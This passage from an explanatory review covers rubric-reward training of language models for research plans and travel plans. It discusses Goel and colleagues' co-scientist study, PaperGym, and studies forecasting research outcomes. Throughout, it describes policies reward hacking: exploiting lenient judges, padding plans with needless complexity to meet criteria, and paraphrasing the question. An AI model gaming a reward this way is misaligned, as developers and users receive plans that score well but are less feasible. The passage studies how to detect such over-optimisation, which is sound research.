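The gap is normally negative because the answers are more probable when the policy can see the rubric. As the gap approaches zero, the policy writes without the rubric much as it would with it. The comparison makes sense because answers written with the rubric are good by the panel's standards. On the medical prompts, even the untrained model scored 0.75 when it could read the criteria, whereas the policy trained with the weak judge never scored above 0.38 without them.

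In each of the four main runs, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97. The gap was closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With the weak judge, the gap stopped improving partway through training and in some cases reversed, which is the signal a developer would need. The same happened with the 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies.

But the gap measures progress towards the rubric, so it can detect when the model exploits the judge but not when the rubric omits something. A held-out judge that uses the same rubric has the same limitation. In the medical run with the strong judge, both signals were at their best near the end of training, yet when the panel judged without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model's answers to the final policy's. To catch an omission, a developer needs some comparisons made without the rubric. For the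 two-day trip, this could mean regularly showing a few travellers the request and two plans, one from the current policy and one from before training, and asking which they would rather follow.

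## Does training make plans clearer and more feasible?

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write research plans. They then asked experts to compare its plans with the untrained model's on clarity, feasibility and how well they met the stated requirements. The experts usually preferred the trained model's plans overall, but found them less feasible and slightly less clear.

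### Rubrics taken from published papers

Each task in the study is a research goal that describes a problem and its constraints, and the model being trained has to write a plan for tackling it. Goel and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used language models to extract the goals from published papers. Llama-4-Maverick picked out up to three new insights from each paper and, for each insight, wrote a goal, 15 criteria and a reference solution summarising the paper's approach. Claude Sonnet 4 then cut the criteria to ten and kept the best goal from each paper. The machine-learning set has 6,872 goals for training and 685 for testing.

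One goal is to find a fully automated way to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. Some of its ten criteria repeat requirements in the goal, such as full automation. Others add requirements that aren't in the goal, such as a rule for when to stop revising the documentation.

The policy was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and a frozen copy of the same model acted as the judge. The judge's task was easier than the policy's because it could see the criteria and the reference solution. For each criterion, it checked the relevant part of the plan against seven general guidelines, which ask whether that part:

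- handles everything in the criterion
- gives specific details
- has no overlooked flaws
- justifies its choices
- avoids unnecessary cost and effort
- raises no ethical problems
- is consistent with the rest of the plan

A criterion counted as met only if the judge found no violation of any guideline. The reward was the share of criteria met, minus 1 if the plan ran over 750 words or lacked the required tags. Goel and colleagues added the word limit because early training runs had produced much longer plans. But a short plan can still require a lot of work, such as pretraining a new language model.

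### What the experts preferred

Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared the two models' plans for 100 of the test goals. Three experts rated each pair, with 45 minutes for each rating.

| Question | Preferred the trained model's plan |
| --- | --- |
| Which better meets the requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better outcomes? | 73.4% |
| Which is the sounder investigation? | 72.5% |
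| Which is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which is clearer to execute? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

With about 300 ratings per question, the margin of error is between five and six percentage points if the ratings are independent. The feasibility result is therefore well below an even split, while the clarity result is only just below it. The clarity result is a little surprising because the experts noted that the untrained model's plans were simpler but often vague. A plan with fewer steps may be easier to follow even when each step has less detail.

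In this study, the more feasible plan was the one with fewer unnecessary steps and less unnecessary complexity. Difficult steps were allowed if the plan justified them. The criterion didn't cover whether a graduate student could finish the work or whether the data existed, so a short plan that relied on a nonexistent dataset could win. Extremely costly steps counted as a failure to meet the requirements, which was a separate question and the one on which the trained model did best. The study therefore shows that training made plans needlessly complicated, but not that it made them impossible to carry out.

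### How the reward let complexity grow

Goel and colleagues attribute the extra complexity to the training judge. During training, that judge gave the plans increasingly better scores for cost and effort, while Claude Sonnet 4, the held-out judge, gave them increasingly worse ones. (The paper's text and the graph caption differ on which lines belong to which judge.) A separate test supports this explanation. Three stronger models scored the trained policies below the untrained one on cost and effort in all three subject areas, but above it on most of the other guidelines.

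A better judge might not be enough, though. The researchers also trained a smaller policy with 4 billion parameters, once on the criteria and guidelines together and once on the criteria alone. Model judges preferred the plans from the combined training 69.1% of the time overall and 74.8% of the time on clarity, but only 28.6% of the time on feasibility. Adding the guidelines made the plans look less feasible, even though one guideline concerns cost. Like the medical rubrics described earlier, the guidelines mostly reward adding material, which may have outweighed the one on cost. The combined training also ran for 200 steps, compared with 100 for training on the criteria alone, which may explain part of the difference.

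The scoring rule may also contribute. A plan that omits something a criterion requires already fails that criterion, so adding an elaborate step to cover it can't lower the criterion's score, and the reward goes up if the judge overlooks the extra work. The judge also checks efficiency separately for each criterion, and ten efficient components can still add up to too much work. Similarly, six sights might each be cheap and close to the hotel, but a traveller on a two-day trip may not have time for all of them.

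### What the model judges can tell

After about 120 training steps, the training judge's overall score kept rising while Claude's began to diverge from it. This is the over-optimisation seen in other rubric training. But the experts rated the policy from step 100, which the researchers chose because Claude scored it highest on a separate set of goals. The plans had already become less feasible by then, so stopping at the peak of an overall score can still leave some criteria worse than before training. The experts didn't rate any later version, so the divergence doesn't show when the plans stopped improving by their standards.

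Claude was also a doubtful substitute for the experts. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the majority of the three experts about which plan was better, with Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) in brackets.

| Judge | Overall | Clear to execute | Feasible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-Thinking | 75.3% (0.44) | 65.8% (0.33) | 70.9% (0.23) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% (0.27) | 50.0% (0.09) | 62.8% (0.16) |
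| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.0% (0.08) | 64.1% (0.22) | 73.3% (0.20) |
| Majority of the three | 69.2% (0.30) | – | – |

The jury's kappa, 0.297 before rounding, is significantly above chance. Goel and colleagues conclude that model grading is noisy for individual plans but useful in aggregate. That is reasonable if the errors are random, but averaging over many plans doesn't remove an error that affects them all, such as a tolerance for complexity. The jury's kappa also covers only overall preference. No single judge had a kappa above 0.23 on feasibility, so the jury's result is weak evidence that models could replace experts in judging it.

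The experts may not have agreed much among themselves either. All three preferred the same plan on 33 goals, choosing the trained model's plan on 31 of them. If each expert had simply picked the trained model's plan 70% of the time, regardless of the goal, all three would have agreed on

$$0.7^3 + 0.3^3 = 0.37$$

or about 37 goals in 100. Tied scores could have lowered the observed number, but it suggests that the experts had little shared view of which particular plans were better. The low kappa may therefore reflect their disagreement as much as the jury's mistakes.

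Goel and colleagues also trained models on medical papers and on recent preprints from eight other subject areas, with only language models judging the results. Rubric scores rose in both cases. But when the judges compared whole plans, Claude chose the trained model's plan only 29% of the time on each set, while Gemini chose it 65% of the time on the preprints and 69% in medicine. Without expert ratings, it is unclear which judge was more accurate.

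### Criteria that the question doesn't give away

A policy can also earn marks by repeating the question. If a goal requires full automation and a criterion checks for it, a lenient judge may accept a sentence that merely promises it. In *PaperGym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a language model identify which criteria it could infer from the question alone. It flagged 31.3% of the criteria in Goel and colleagues' machine-learning set, but only 3.7% in a new set of 20,000 tasks. Wang and colleagues drew each question in the new set from a paper's goal and background, and used the paper's method and experiments to select the criteria.

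This reduces the reward for paraphrase, but some overlap between question and criteria is useful. If a traveller has 200 euros to spend, the rubric should check the budget, even though anyone could infer that criterion from the request. For stated constraints, it makes more sense to keep the criterion and require an explanation of how the plan meets it.

PaperGym uses the same seven guidelines as Goel and colleagues but scores them separately from the ten criteria specific to each task. If $r_{\text{spec}}$ is the share of specific criteria met and $r_{\text{gen}}$ the share of guidelines met, the reward is

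$$r = 0.7\,r_{\text{spec}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{gen}}$$

Each specific criterion is therefore worth 0.7/10 = 0.07, and the guideline on cost is worth 0.3/7, or about 0.043. A plan that adds an expensive step to meet one more criterion gains 0.07 and loses at most 0.043, so even a judge that marked cost perfectly would reward the step. Under Goel and colleagues' rule, a perfect judge would give the step no credit.

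Wang and colleagues used three language models, and no human raters, to compare plans on "execution quality", which combines clarity, feasibility and structure. They didn't measure feasibility separately. The policy, with 1.7 billion parameters, first learned to imitate a copy of itself that could see the rubric, and then trained with GRPO. After the imitation stage, the judges preferred its plans to the untrained model's on execution quality 71.9% of the time. After GRPO, that figure fell to 66.3%, while the figure for novel insight rose from 63.2% to 80.0%. Wang and colleagues attribute part of this pattern to reward hacking, in which the policy wrote longer and more complex plans to match more criteria.

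That agrees with the complexity Goel and colleagues' experts noticed, although PaperGym's policy still beat its untrained version on execution quality. The combined measure can't show whether clarity or feasibility declined. The two moved in opposite directions for the 4-billion-parameter policy, and when that happens, a combined score could stay level while plans become clearer but less feasible.

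### Judging a plan before anyone tries it

All these ratings are forecasts, because nobody carried out the plans. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how accurate such forecasts are. They randomly assigned research ideas about language models to 43 researchers, who spent an average of 103 hours carrying them out and wrote short papers on the results. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and a system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Experts had scored the ideas beforehand, and 58 reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing where the ideas came from.

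| Score out of 10 | Before execution | After execution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effectiveness, human ideas | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Effectiveness, AI ideas | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall, human ideas | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| Overall, AI ideas | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas before execution but lower afterwards. With so few projects, the lower final scores could be due to chance, but the AI ideas' scores fell by more than the human ideas' scores, and that difference is statistically significant. Scores before execution also did little to predict which ideas within each group would succeed. For effectiveness, the correlation between scores before and after execution was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ideas. However, with only 24 AI ideas and 19 human ideas, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation. It is therefore better evidence that experts overrated the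 AI ideas as a group than that they can't rank ideas at all.

Reviewers didn't score feasibility after execution, but the changes researchers made while carrying out the ideas provide some evidence about it. They could alter the details of an experiment but not the proposed method, and they made about three changes per idea for both AI and human ideas. Six of the AI ideas had called for people to rate a model's outputs, and the researchers switched to automatic evaluation to save time and money. None of the human ideas needed that change. A plan to recruit native speakers had been a major reason for one AI idea's high excitement score, but the researcher dropped that step, and a reviewer of the finished project criticised it for having no manual evaluation.

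Other problems were easier to detect in advance. A careful search could have found that one AI idea named a dataset that doesn't exist and that another called for a comparison method that can't run on models whose internals are hidden. Another project ended early because the idea was too vague to carry out without inventing the method. Recording which repairs each plan needs, and how serious they are, would measure feasibility more directly than asking which of two plans looks simpler.

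### Predicting the outcome

Si and colleagues suggest training reward models to predict outcomes, so that developers don't have to carry out every idea. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a system built on GPT-4.1 that picked the more effective of two research ideas 64.4% of the time, beating human experts. The system was 63.6% accurate on 35 unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) draws 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards and uses them to train models with 8 billion parameters.

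Newer models can also estimate how large an effect will be. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, collected 288 model-written ideas for changing solutions to eight machine-learning tasks. Each predictor saw the current code, its score and the proposed change, and estimated the new score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would improve for 82% of the ideas. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the actual changes, where 1 would be a perfect linear fit. Under a simple statistical model, choosing the idea it ranks highest would bring 70% (√0.49) of the gain from choosing the best idea. Its R² ranged from 0.94 on classifying toxic comments to 0.39 on identifying dog breeds, so a developer couldn't assume the overall R² would hold for a new task.

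*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well models design experiments, found a similar level of skill. Models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and earlier results. They have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a naive forecast, which assumes that the next score will equal the last one, and the highest accuracy that random variation between runs allows.

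Both studies test predictions of how well an experiment works once it runs, not whether it can be carried out. Bansal and colleagues excluded 19 ideas because the run had failed or a model had given no usable prediction, and Jaffe and Sherburn removed experiments that their coding agent hadn't implemented successfully. A reward model for feasibility would need the failed runs and implementations in its training data, with labels for what went wrong.

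*Experiments or Outcomes?* (2026) tests feasibility more directly, though for scientific hypotheses rather than plans. On one test set, GPT-5.1 judged feasibility correctly 68% of the time from the hypothesis alone, 70% when it could also read about the experiments, and 66% when it could read about the outcomes instead. These differences are within the margin of error, so the extra information didn't clearly improve the model's judgement.

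### When someone can run the plan

A developer who has the resources to run the plans doesn't need to forecast whether they are feasible. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025), a survey, calls execution the most direct signal of feasibility, since it shows whether an idea works and not just whether it sounds plausible. In machine learning, a coding agent can carry out a plan, and the reward can depend on whether the experiment finished, what it cost and what it achieved. Simulators can provide similar feedback for some questions in chemistry and materials science.

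Executing a plan could also help measure its clarity. Bansal and colleagues had two models implement the same 66 ideas, and the results were nearly identical for 58 of them. Ideas that specified exact settings gave the same result whichever model implemented them. Some of the exceptions left choices open, such as which extra data to use, so the two models effectively ran different experiments. A developer could give one plan to several agents and check whether they build the same thing. Someone would still have to inspect the differences, because a few in the study came from mistakes by one of the models. The test also wouldn't show whether a person would find the plan easy to follow.

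The cost of carrying out the plans depends on whether people or coding agents do the work. Goel and colleagues trained for 100 steps with a batch size of 64, which means at least 6,400 plans. If each plan took 103 hours to carry out, like the projects in Si and colleagues' study, the total would be about 660,000 hours. Coding agents are far cheaper. In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 could use up to 40 hours of GPU time on a run, which included many experiments, and the average run cost 282 dollars. At that price, 6,400 runs would cost about 1.8 million dollars, which a large AI company could afford.

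Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems that fit on one GPU and can be scored quickly and reliably. When they repeated the test on four of these problems with the scoring method hidden, the two models they tried used computing time about half as efficiently, although four tasks are too few to be sure of the effect. Many research problems have no such score, so someone would still have to judge the result after running the experiment.

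Some plans can't be tried out during training. Goel and colleagues point out that medicine has no simulator accurate enough to stand in for patients, and that testing a half-trained policy's plans on real people would raise ethical concerns. The two-day trip is harmless to test, but GRPO might compare eight plans for the same weekend, and the traveller can take only one. We could only guess whether the traveller would have felt rushed on the other seven.
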